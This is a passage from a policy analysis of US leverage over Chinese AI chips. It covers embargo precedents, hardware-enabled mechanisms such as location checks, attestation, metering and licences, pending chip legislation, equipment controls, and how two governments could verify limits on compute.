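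But a supplier can keep its leverage after a rival survives, as long as the rival can't replace it. Lynas survived, yet Chinese licensing rules could still stop foreign car factories in 2025, because Lynas was too small and had not yet replaced China in refining the heavier metals. The European enrichment plants, by contrast, could soon have replaced the United States completely. Huawei is closer to Lynas than to Urenco. It will probably survive whatever Washington does, but it can't yet make enough chips, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory. If Chinese memory plants grow on schedule, Huawei could become more like Urenco between 2028 and 2030.

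What a relaxation can achieve in the meantime depends on how the original supplier's costs compare with its rival's. By 1985 Urenco was a third cheaper than the United States, so customers had little reason to return even though the United States was taking orders again. Chinese rare earths were cheaper than Molycorp's, and customers returned to China at once. Chinese AI chips still cost more to make than Nvidia's for the same performance, so an American offer has some appeal. That could change if SMIC's yields keep rising or if somebody in China finds a better way to build AI systems, as Urenco found a better way to enrich uranium with the centrifuge.

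Chip buyers may be easier to win back than uranium buyers in one respect. Utilities in the 1970s signed uranium contracts for ten years or more, whereas cloud companies add chips every year and replace old ones after several, so a returning supplier can compete for each new purchase. But frequent purchases may not be enough. French mills replaced their machines about once a decade, and the industry still stayed where the blockade had put it, because owners could install the new machines where there were already experienced spinners.

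Distrust also lasted longer than the restrictions that caused it. Uranium customers demanded the right to cancel after the order book reopened, and satellite buyers still worried about the ITAR three years after the reform. Rare-earth buyers seem to be the exception, since many went back to China within five years of the 2010 crisis. They more likely did so because each company wanted the cheapest metal and left the risk to others than because they trusted Beijing again. A government that wants to keep its companies from returning to a foreign supplier has to intervene, as Japan's did and as China's is doing now.

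### Why five cases cannot give a probability

These cases are too few to give a useful estimate of the chance of recovering leverage. Access returned in four of the five cases, and the supplier clearly had strong leverage again in one of those four. Even if the four were a random sample of independent cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of recovery would run from less than 1% to 81%.

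These cases aren't a random sample either. People remember embargoes with dramatic consequences, such as a new foreign rival or a bankruptcy. If a supplier cut off its customers for a year and they all came back, economists had little reason to write about it. The uranium and satellite cases are well known largely because they went badly for the United States, so this list probably makes permanent loss look more common than it is.

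The count also depends on arbitrary choices about which customers and which date to consider. Satellites could count as a partial recovery or a permanent loss, depending on whether one looks at European or Chinese customers. In rare earths, China recovered leverage over American car makers but less over Japan. An analyst writing in 2013, when new mines were open and prices were falling, could reasonably have concluded that China had squandered its leverage.

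## Setting the date for hardware-based safety mechanisms

Washington got its customers to accept safeguards on uranium while they had almost nowhere else to buy it. Setting similar conditions on AI chips takes longer. An inspector can visit a reactor that is already running, but many proposed safety conditions for chips need a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature in or attached to the chip that reports, verifies or limits how or where people use it. Engineers have to develop the mechanism, and then chips with it must replace those without it. This work has to start well before the leverage is gone, and how early depends on the mechanism.

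### What four mechanisms could do

Ping-based location verification checks where a chip is by timing its reply to a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. A chip in Shenzhen that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. The check fails if somebody copies the chip's key to a machine there.

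In remote attestation, a chip signs a report of its identity and its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, with a key fused into the chip at the factory. A server checks the report against a list of approved firmware versions. Later forms of attestation might also cover the work the chip is doing. A developer could then show an inspector that it had run a particular safety test, or had kept a banned dataset out of training, without revealing the model. Ansari notes that the protected mode this requires did not yet work across several chips, so it could not cover frontier training.

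On-chip metering counts the operations a chip performs, so an inspector can check whether a training run stayed under an agreed limit. Ansari describes three designs. One scatters small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100. Another puts a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, inside an enclosure that wipes its secrets if someone breaks in. The cheapest reuses the H100's existing performance counters. Ansari considers it the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because those counters were built for debugging and firmware can access them.

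A hardware-enforced licence is a signed permission that a chip needs to keep working and that an authority must renew. In a scheme from the research organisation RAND, a chip whose licence runs out falls to 1% of its normal performance. Of the four mechanisms, this is the most powerful for safety because it could stop a dangerous training run years after the chips were sold. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggested that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in restricted places. Importing countries have an obvious reason to refuse such a feature. They might find it more acceptable if several governments shared the power to renew licences, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

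| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | On chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Near-term in software; needs research to resist serious tampering | Yes, if the chip has a signing key |
| Remote attestation | Near-term in commercial form; needs research to resist a state | Yes on recent chips, for identity and firmware |
| On-chip metering | Needs research | Only the weak version, with existing counters |
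| Hardware-enforced licence | Needs research | Probably not in a form the owner couldn't remove |

Even a firmware update reaches only the owners who install it. Somebody who has smuggled chips into China will not volunteer.

### The least ready mechanisms are the ones treaties need

These four are among 20 mechanisms that Ansari rates on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. Seven are for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Many of the deployable ones, such as cloud companies' billing records, electricity monitoring and visits by inspectors, hardly involve the chip. A treaty between rivals would most need metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches, all of which still need research. The ratings rest on published work, so a chipmaker could privately be further ahead.

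Treaties are harder mainly because the potential cheater is a state. A company trying to avoid a reporting rule will mostly attack the software, but a state has laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits with an ion beam. It would have to do this one chip at a time, though, and Ansari thinks altering thousands would be implausibly expensive. The paper therefore recommends mechanisms that show evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, instead of trying to make tampering impossible. This is sensible, but the evidence is useful only if inspectors can get into the building, and for chips in China they would need Beijing's permission.

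Ansari takes the main timing estimate from Aarne and colleagues (2024). They thought leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and that another 4 years would pass before enough chips had them. If companies had begun when that estimate appeared, the first chips with them would have shipped between 2025 and 2028.

Since then, companies have made the most progress on mechanisms that need no new hardware. Developers have demonstrated ping-based location checks on the H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In 2025 Nvidia introduced monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, and by November 2026 it covered more than 100,000 chips. Metering has progressed much less. In April 2026 Ansari still cited an assessment that had found no working prototype of on-chip mechanisms.

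If development of metering started in January 2027, the estimate implies that it would first ship between mid-2028 and the start of 2031 and be widely used between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Chinese plants might replace foreign memory between 2028 and 2030. On that schedule, metering could spread through data centres in the rest of the world, but it would arrive in China as the foreign share of new chips was disappearing.

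A meter introduced late would also be a weaker guide to what models can do. Developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed limit on computing gradually lets through more capable models. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the computing that pre-training took. A developer could also train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays under the limit.

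### Calculating coverage

Coverage is the share of a country's working AI computing power that carries a given mechanism. Suppose the country adds A_t units of computing in year t, a share f_t of them foreign, and chips last L years. If every foreign chip shipped from year s onward has the mechanism, then at the end of year T

coverage = (f_s·A_s + … + f_T·A_T) / (A_{T−L+1} + … + A_T)

The top line counts foreign chips with the mechanism, and the bottom line counts every chip that still works. (If s is more than L years ago, the top line starts at T−L+1 too.)

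In an invented example, chips last five years and the foreign share of new chips falls from 45% in year 1 to 5% in year 5. The last two columns show coverage at the end of year 5, first for a country that adds 100 units every year, then for one that starts at 100 and doubles its additions each year.

| Mechanism ships from | Foreign share of that year's chips | Coverage, constant additions | Coverage, doubling additions |
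|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 45% | 25% | 13% |
| Year 2 | 35% | 16% | 12% |
| Year 3 | 25% | 9% | 10% |
| Year 4 | 15% | 4% | 6% |
| Year 5 | 5% | 1% | 3% |

If additions are constant, the country gains 500 units over five years, of which 45 + 35 + 25 + 15 + 5 = 125 are foreign. A mechanism that ships from year 1 therefore covers 25% of the total, while one that ships from year 4 covers only 15 + 5 = 20 units, or 4%. If additions double each year, the country has 3,100 units at the end, of which 45 + 70 + 100 + 120 + 80 = 415 are foreign. A mechanism that ships from year 1 then covers about 13% of the total, and one that ships from year 4 covers 120 + 80 = 200 units, or about 6%.

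Fast growth lowers the best achievable coverage because most of the stock is recent, and few of the recent chips are foreign. It also reduces the coverage lost to delay, because the older chips that missed the mechanism are a smaller share of the stock. Chips from years 1 to 3 make up 60% of the stock with constant additions but only 23% with doubling. Waiting until year 4 therefore loses 21 of a possible 25 percentage points of coverage with constant additions and 7 of 13 with doubling.

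Growth in shipments also affects how long deployment takes, for which Aarne and colleagues allowed 4 years. If chips last five years and shipments are constant, 4 years of shipments make up 80% of the stock. If shipments double each year, 3 years of shipments make up 90%. So if all new chips carried the mechanism, as they might in a country that buys only from Nvidia, deployment could take less than 4 years.

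Delay reduces coverage much less if the mechanism also works on older chips. If such a mechanism became available in year 4 and half the owners of earlier foreign chips installed it, coverage would be 14.5% instead of 4%, assuming chips are added at a constant rate. This makes a modest software check more useful than one would expect from its security rating.

China's position in 2026 looks roughly like year 2 of the example. Foreign chips, legal and smuggled, made up about a third of the computing that Chinese firms added inside China that year. If that share then fell by ten percentage points a year, it would reach 5% in 2029. A mechanism in every foreign chip from January 2028, year 4 of the example, would cover 4% to 6% of the computing stock in China at the end of 2029. This estimate is generous, because smugglers brought in about three-fifths of the foreign computing added in 2026.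 Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total computing through 2025, a total that seems to exclude computing Chinese firms rent abroad.

Rented chips offer much higher coverage. They supply about 23% of the computing that Chinese firms use, and they sit in data centres whose owners want to keep buying from Nvidia. But a location check on a rented chip in Malaysia only confirms that the chip is where it is allowed to be. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. Safety conditions mostly concern the last of these. Location verification helps Washington slow a rival by making smuggling harder, but it could cover every rented chip without revealing anything about the models that Chinese firms train on them.

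### What location checks can catch

The most thorough assessment of location verification is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in September 2026. It compares five kinds of method:

- physical inspections
- inspections by mail
- inspections by video
- inventory software
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and pings

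A good method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. One of them told Tavenner that pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

CSET is still lukewarm about a ping system. It thinks the system would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that supporters have paid too little attention to its shortcomings. The best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so the system can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. Well-resourced opponents might also fake a chip's location. A chip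 that stops responding may be in China or may just have broken down, so someone has to check in person. CSET recommends letting companies try different methods first, with one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after a resale.

The equipment is cheap. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari cites a lower estimate of under $1 million over several years for a few dozen servers. Both are tiny compared with the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in one quarter of 2026. The larger costs are probably in keeping the records up to date and following up leads.

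On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia has not said when the rule starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation, in which the chip reports on itself, and Nvidia supports that only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Converge Digest (2026) reported in May that the basic monitoring software also runs on the older Hopper generation. The H20 and H200 are Hopper chips, so Nvidia's tool can't yet attest the main AI chips that Washington has licensed for China. The limit seems to be in the software, since the H100 used in the demonstration is also a Hopper chip.

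### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The bill would require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export, require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and give the industry 180 days to comply.

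The later text is slower and more flexible. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version for the House defence bill in June. The Commerce Department could accept regular audits, statements from a reliable company that it still controls its chips, or ping-based checks, and it could vary the requirement by region. If this version became law at the end of December 2026, its deadlines would fall as follows:

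- Late July 2027: the department tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose.
- Late September 2027: it publishes draft rules.
- End of December 2027: exported chips must have a mechanism.
- End of December 2028: the department completes its first study of stronger mechanisms, followed by one more each year for three years.
- End of December 2030: the last date for requiring any stronger mechanisms that come out of the first study.

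These dates are deadlines, and the department could act sooner. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, urges it to do so and suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a data centre could hide evidence before a visit. If the department waits until the deadlines, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until after Chinese memory plants have ended Huawei's dependence on foreign suppliers.

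Huizenga's text also states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which disables a chip outside a permitted area), or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. The first stage would therefore be limited to what software can do, and the law would advance metering and licences only through research and the later studies.

The department may also waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if its other export powers haven't dealt with the wide availability of foreign chips that lack the mechanisms. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. So once Huawei can supply enough chips to buyers around the world, the department would have grounds to stop requiring the mechanisms in Nvidia's chips.

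On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval Congress needed to attach them to the annual defence bill. As of 4 December, Congress had not published the final text, which could differ from Huizenga's. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment and its servicing.

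### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said that Nvidia's own staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. Better evidence that tracking is feasible came two and a half weeks later, when Nvidia decided to make its own tool compulsory for some customers. That decision makes it hard to call tracking in general infeasible, but it doesn't settle whether a worldwide ping system would work, because a network of trusted servers is harder to arrange than a chip's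 signed report about itself.

IAPS thought a firmware-based system might take as little as six months, and recent Nvidia chips already contain the key for signing replies. Some critics of the original 180-day deadline pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, but that would matter only if the mechanism needed new circuits.

Nvidia's objection to backdoors concerns a different kind of mechanism from a location check, which doesn't require a way to switch a chip off. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, says that the law "explicitly forbids" kill switches. This overstates at least Huizenga's version, which says only that it doesn't direct the department to require them and leaves the department's other export powers untouched. A suspicious official in Beijing would notice that this is weaker than a ban.

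### Whether mechanisms drive buyers away

The industry's most serious worry is that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips and buy from Huawei. China has already shown how this might begin. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it expected to resume selling the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features on exported chips but published no evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) and argued that such features would give hackers a way in.

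Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20, but there is little sign that fear of backdoors was the main reason. In 2026 officials let in some H200s, from the same generation as the H20, even though Congress was by then closer to requiring tracking. The complaint about backdoors seems to have given Beijing a respectable argument for a restriction it wanted for other reasons.

That is weak reassurance, because the H20 dispute was about a feature that Nvidia said the chip did not have. Chinese buyers have not yet had to decide whether to accept a chip with a compulsory mechanism. Beijing would probably react more strongly to a licence that lets a foreign government disable the chip than to a check on its location.

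The coverage example shows how many buyers a mechanism can drive away before introducing it early becomes a mistake. Suppose a mechanism that ships from year 1 loses a fixed share of foreign sales to domestic chips each year, while one that ships from year 4 loses none. Starting in year 1 still gives higher coverage unless it loses more than 84% of sales with constant additions, or 52% with doubling additions. Losses that large seem unlikely for a software check that hardly affects performance, but a remote off-switch might well cause them.

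However, coverage doesn't measure all of the harm an early mechanism could do. If the mechanism made the foreign share fall a year sooner, to 35% in year 1 and nothing by year 5, coverage would be 16% instead of 25%, still four times the coverage from waiting until year 4. But the supplier would also lose a year of its power to slow the country down or bargain with it, and Huawei would get an extra year's orders. This matters less while Huawei is sold out, because most of the buyers who refuse Nvidia's chips would go without.

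### Early, late or in exchange for better chips

Switching costs, as in the earlier example of a Chinese cloud firm, are a reason to introduce the mechanisms early. A firm still using Nvidia chips would accept a costly mechanism to avoid the expense of switching. Once it had moved to Huawei, it might need Nvidia's whole advantage to cover the cost of returning, which would leave nothing to offset the cost of a mechanism.

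The argument for waiting is that early mechanisms may be bad. A flaw in a circuit lasts as long as the chip, and a meter that a laboratory can fool may be worse than none if inspectors rely on it. This is a good reason to delay hardware licences but not location checks, because companies can update software, and the trial period CSET suggests would expose problems while few decisions depended on the results.

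A supplier could also put the mechanism in a better chip. At a 10% yearly chance of a cut-off, the cloud firm needed a gain of $30 million a year to return. If a newer chip were worth $70 million a year to the firm, it would return even if the mechanism cost it almost $40 million a year. Better chips can also compensate for a late start. In the example with constant additions, a mechanism that ships from year 3 covers only 9% of the stock. If better chips held the foreign share at 45% from then on, the mechanism would cover 27%, slightly more than one that ships from year 1 without better chips.

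The drawback is that the country gets better chips, and in a shortage most of them add to its total computing power. A government that mainly wants to slow China down should refuse the trade, while one that cares more about verifying how China uses its chips might accept it. Beijing would also have to agree, and it has more reason to if the mechanism gives Washington information but no control.

A version of this exchange already works outside China. An American company that sells servers in Malaysia told Martin it would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for chips. Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would consider whether it could relax controls on countries whose chips have mechanisms. But the AI Overwatch Act would rule out the most attractive offer to China until about the middle of 2028. Congress would be requiring mechanisms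 in exported chips while blocking the exports most likely to put them in Chinese data centres. That makes sense as a way to slow a rival, but it wastes some of the last years in which Chinese firms will badly want American chips, if the aim is to get safety mechanisms into China.

Suppose the window for attaching conditions to chips sold in China closes at the end of 2030, the late end of the range for Chinese memory. To reach more than the last few purchases, a mechanism should ship at least two years earlier, by the end of 2028. A software location check takes six months to a year to introduce, so work on it could begin as late as the end of 2027. Metering takes 18 months to 4 years to develop, so work on it should have started between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2027. Engineers could still meet the deadline if the fastest estimate is right and they begin almost at once. If the window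 closes at the end of 2028 instead, work on metering needed to start by the middle of 2025 at the latest, and metering in China will depend on Beijing's consent.

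## Governing compute when the supplier can no longer insist

Once China makes enough AI chips for its own companies, the United States can't set terms by offering or withholding Nvidia's. Chinese chip plants would probably still need foreign machines for some years, so some leverage would remain further up the supply chain. Beyond that, any limit on Chinese computing would need Beijing's consent, and the two governments would have to find ways of checking each other's data centres.

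### Leverage over the machines

An AI chip can run for years without help from its maker, but chipmaking machines need constant maintenance. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' plants to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. Withholding chips mostly slows the growth of a country's computing, while withholding parts and servicing could also cut the output of its existing plants. Some experts think the affected machines would stop working within a year.

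American toolmakers already may not service advanced Chinese plants, and the MATCH Act would put similar limits on Dutch and Japanese ones. Its sponsors want to stop rivals from buying "chokepoint" tools that they can't build themselves, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. The text that four senators introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), sets these deadlines, counted from the day it becomes law:

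- 60 days: the Commerce and State Departments list the machines and plants that the controls cover.
- 150 days: allies must have matching controls. The departments can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days.
- After that: the Commerce Department applies American controls to machines from any ally that has not acted.

The legal basis for the last step is that the machines contain American parts or rely on American technology, and any amount of American content would be enough. The bill covers immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which SMIC uses for its most advanced chips, and tools that make the vertical connections in stacked memory, so it would affect high-bandwidth memory, China's tightest constraint. Servicing includes repairs, software updates, training and technical advice.

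Faisal reports that during talks on adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, negotiators softened the servicing provision so that companies such as ASML would need American permission instead of facing a complete ban. But on 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the bill too broad and thought it might be delayed until the following year. If it becomes law at the end of December, the deadline for allies will be the end of May 2027, or the end of August with the extension.

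### Why allies have to take part

No American company makes advanced lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron could replace some of the other tools that American firms withhold. The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore have to cooperate for the controls to work, which would cost their countries a good deal. ASML earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2025, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk. CSIS also expects China to retaliate, probably by restricting critical minerals, and warns that disrupting Chinese memory makers would worsen a worldwide shortage of memory chips.

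The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The Dutch trade minister also flew to Washington to lobby against the bill, so the dispute is real, even though a Chinese state outlet has an interest in emphasizing disagreements between allies.

In 1982, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the chip dispute is different because the allies have had years of negotiation and stand to lose money, not security. Even so, the bill's ultimate penalty, cutting a company off from American technology, would be hard to impose on ASML because doing so could disrupt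 TSMC's production of Nvidia's chips, which depends on ASML's machines.

### The same problem one layer up

The bill counts a machine as a chokepoint if China and the other restricted countries can't make one that is good enough, in volumes that meet 75% of their demand. "Good enough" means that chipmakers elsewhere would be as happy to use it as the market leader's product. This standard is demanding because Chinese plants could get by with machines that TSMC would never choose. A machine could therefore stay on the list of chokepoints long after withholding it had stopped doing much harm. The test also refers to what China can make on the day the bill becomes law, so later Chinese progress might not take a machine off the list.

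ChinaTalk describes how Chinese plants might cope. Most of the engineers who service foreign machines in China are local hires whom Chinese plants could employ directly. Replacement parts would be harder to get. A lithography machine regularly needs a new laser, usually from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. The Chinese company RSLaser might supply a substitute, and unauthorised makers already copy many other parts. Chinese etching and deposition tools are good enough, or nearly so, for advanced chips, but Chinese toolmakers couldn't quickly build enough of them.

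Lithography is the exception, with Chinese production meeting only about 1% of the country's needs, according to a CSIS estimate. In December 2025 Beijing introduced a rule requiring chip plants to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese makers, but reaching 50% would not halve their dependence on foreign suppliers. A plant with Chinese tools for every other step still can't make chips without lithography, so leverage over equipment lasts until China can replace foreign lithography machines.

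CSIS argues that each new restriction shortens the period in which Western equipment remains indispensable. Ball makes the same argument about chips, and evidence that earlier controls brought Chinese suppliers more customers supports it. But suppliers need more than customers to build a lithography machine. ASML needed decades, so controls could speed up Chinese work considerably and still leave several years of leverage.

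By putting the controls into law, the bill would also make them harder for a president to lift. That would strengthen the United States' power to slow China down but weaken its power to bargain. ChinaTalk sees an advantage in this, since American negotiators could tell Beijing that they had no power to lift the controls. But it looks like a mistake if the aim is to secure safety conditions. A government could offer parts and servicing only to plants that registered every AI chip they made, which would restore some ability to set conditions after finished chips had lost their appeal. The original bill rules that out with its policy of refusing licences, though the softened version might allow it.

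### What two governments could check

If the United States and China agreed to limit the largest training runs, each would declare its big data centres and let the other side's inspectors visit them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions two limits that often appear in such proposals: 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster of chips and 10²⁵ operations for a training run. A cluster at the first limit, running at full speed, would reach the second in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. An inspector can therefore learn little from a data centre's size about whether its owner is keeping to the agreement.

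Electricity use can help inspectors check how many chips a site is running and, to some extent, what they are doing. A site that declares 20,000 H100s should draw about 25 megawatts before cooling. If it draws 40, the extra 15 megawatts could run another 12,000 chips. The method works for chips of any origin once inspectors have measured how much power each model uses. It works best for verifying a complete pause, because idle chips draw much less. Telling training from inference is harder. Training tends to draw steady power, while inference rises and falls with users' demand through the day, but an operator could run pointless calculations to hide the difference.

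Inspectors could also measure traffic between groups of chips, since large training runs need groups to exchange results. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, trains for 50,000 steps, and requires each group to send two bytes per parameter after every step. Each exchange would then be 2 terabytes. Over a link limited to 1 gigabyte per second, it would take 2,000 seconds, and all the exchanges together would take more than three years. But if the developer exchanged results only every 100 steps and compressed them to a quarter of their size, the total would fall to about three days. The resulting model might be worse, and each group would have to be large enough to train a copy of the model on its own. An agreement would therefore need to limit the size of each group as well as the speed of the links.

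Both methods apply only to chips that inspectors know about. In *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose registers of AI chips, data centres, chip plants and chipmaking equipment, with random inspections of each. Random checks can detect large-scale cheating with few inspections. If a register lists 1 million chips and the owner has secretly moved 10,000, inspectors who ask to see 300 chosen at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1,000 are gone, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

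Inspectors who sample chips from a register can't detect chips that were never registered. As long as Nvidia and TSMC supply most chips, their sales records provide a starting point for the register. For Chinese chips, inspectors would need access to Chinese plants, and even there they could miss a lot. Suppose a plant makes 1 million chips a month and reports that 40% work when 50% actually do. It could divert 100,000 working chips a month, a fifth of its usable output, unless inspectors also counted and tested the rejects. Chinese companies with smuggled Nvidia chips would be reluctant to register them without a promise that Washington would not punish anyone.

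| Check | What it can show | Does it work on chips of any origin? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites and inspections | How many chips are there | Yes |
| Power monitoring | Whether the chips are running, and roughly how many | Yes, after measuring each model |
| Network monitoring | Whether groups of chips are working together | Yes, with equipment suited to each network |
| Chip registers | Which chips exist and who holds them | Yes, with access to plants in both countries |
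| Reports signed by the chip | Which software or model ran | Only if both sides trust the chip |

Searching for undeclared sites would require satellites and spies, as it has for nuclear facilities. A secret site with less energy-efficient chips would be easier to find, because it would need more power for the same computing. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists even the monitoring of known data centres as an open research question. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to build the ability to halt AI development everywhere, so they have no reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

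Catching a cheat is useful only if the other government can respond. Let *G* be what a government gains by cheating undetected, *L* what it loses if the other side catches it, and *p* the chance of being caught. Cheating doesn't pay if

p > G / (G + L)

If a country gains 40 (*G*) from an undetected violation and loses 60 (*L*) when caught, inspectors need to catch more than 40% of violations to deter it. If *L* falls to 20 because losing access to foreign chips no longer matters, they need to catch more than 67%. Deterring a self-sufficient China would therefore require better inspections or some other penalty. The most obvious penalty is for the other side to stop observing the limits too, but this hurts the violator only if it valued those limits.

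### Mechanisms that both sides build

Meters outside the chip can't show how a developer trained or tested a model. Aarne and Petrie propose showing this with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), a larger scheme that includes their registers. A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure, like the one proposed for metering, would check each AI chip's work against agreed rules. In one version, the owner can run anything and can prove what it ran. In another, the processor blocks work that breaks the rules.

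Aarne and Petrie see several advantages in using flexHEG chips for international agreements. A military laboratory could operate with no outside connection and release only a signed statement that it had complied. If the device also enforced the rules, they would still apply to chips smuggled abroad. Governments could also start by using a few flexHEG chips only to run safety tests on finished models. This would give less assurance, since nobody would have verified the training, but it would need far fewer chips.

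The two sides would have to trust the same hardware. Experts from both countries could start from an open design and ask for a justification of every choice. If that isn't enough, they could design the parts together. Aarne and Petrie also describe a version for two blocs that trust only themselves. Each bloc makes its own guarantee processor to the same specification, everything passes through both, and the device locks if their answers differ. Neither bloc could then use a hidden flaw in its own processor undetected. Doubling the parts might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

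Designated approvers would have to consent to any rule change, so neither government could secretly use the device to shut off the other's chips. Updates would expire unless renewed, returning the device to a baseline set of rules. That baseline determines who benefits from a deadlock. If it is strict, the country that most needs large training runs has to compromise. If it is loose, a country that dislikes the current limits can refuse every renewal and wait for them to expire.

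The most serious objection is that a country with its own plants could secretly make chips without the device. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the device can't prevent this. They reply that a model trained in secret would be hard to release without revealing the training, and that companies are unlikely to spend huge sums on a model they can't release. I find the second point weak, since a government might pay for a model that finds weaknesses in foreign computer systems and never release it.

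Tampering is easier to manage when the aim is to limit training than when it is to prevent model theft, because breaking a training limit would still mean altering thousands of devices, while a thief might need to break only one to copy a model. Aarne and Petrie suggest adding to the earlier checks in the plant by examining one in every thousand finished devices in detail. This step alone would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices. They consider the enclosure harder to trust than the processor, because a circuit's logic can be checked mathematically but there is no equivalent proof for physical defences.

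Both governments would also have to give up some sovereignty by letting foreign inspectors work in their chip plants and accepting a foreign veto over the rules on their own computers. China objects strongly to the United States applying its laws to Chinese companies abroad, and Congress would probably object just as strongly to Chinese inspectors in an Nvidia supplier's plant. Joint approval addresses the fear that one side will dominate, but not the objection to accepting any outside authority.

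| Option | Who must consent | Time needed | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment controls | The Netherlands and Japan, or their toolmakers under threat | 150 to 240 days under the bill | Allies resist, or China replaces the machines |
| Mutual inspections | Both governments | Most tools exist; negotiation could take years | Undeclared chips and sites |
| flexHEG | Both governments and their chipmakers | Perhaps 5 to 8 years after they agree on a design | Secret chips, tampering, deadlock over rules |

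The last estimate assumes that flexHEGs take as long as other on-chip mechanisms to develop and spread. Mutual inspections could come first and would still be needed afterwards, because only inspections can find chips that lack flexHEGs.

### Whether two complete stacks help or hurt

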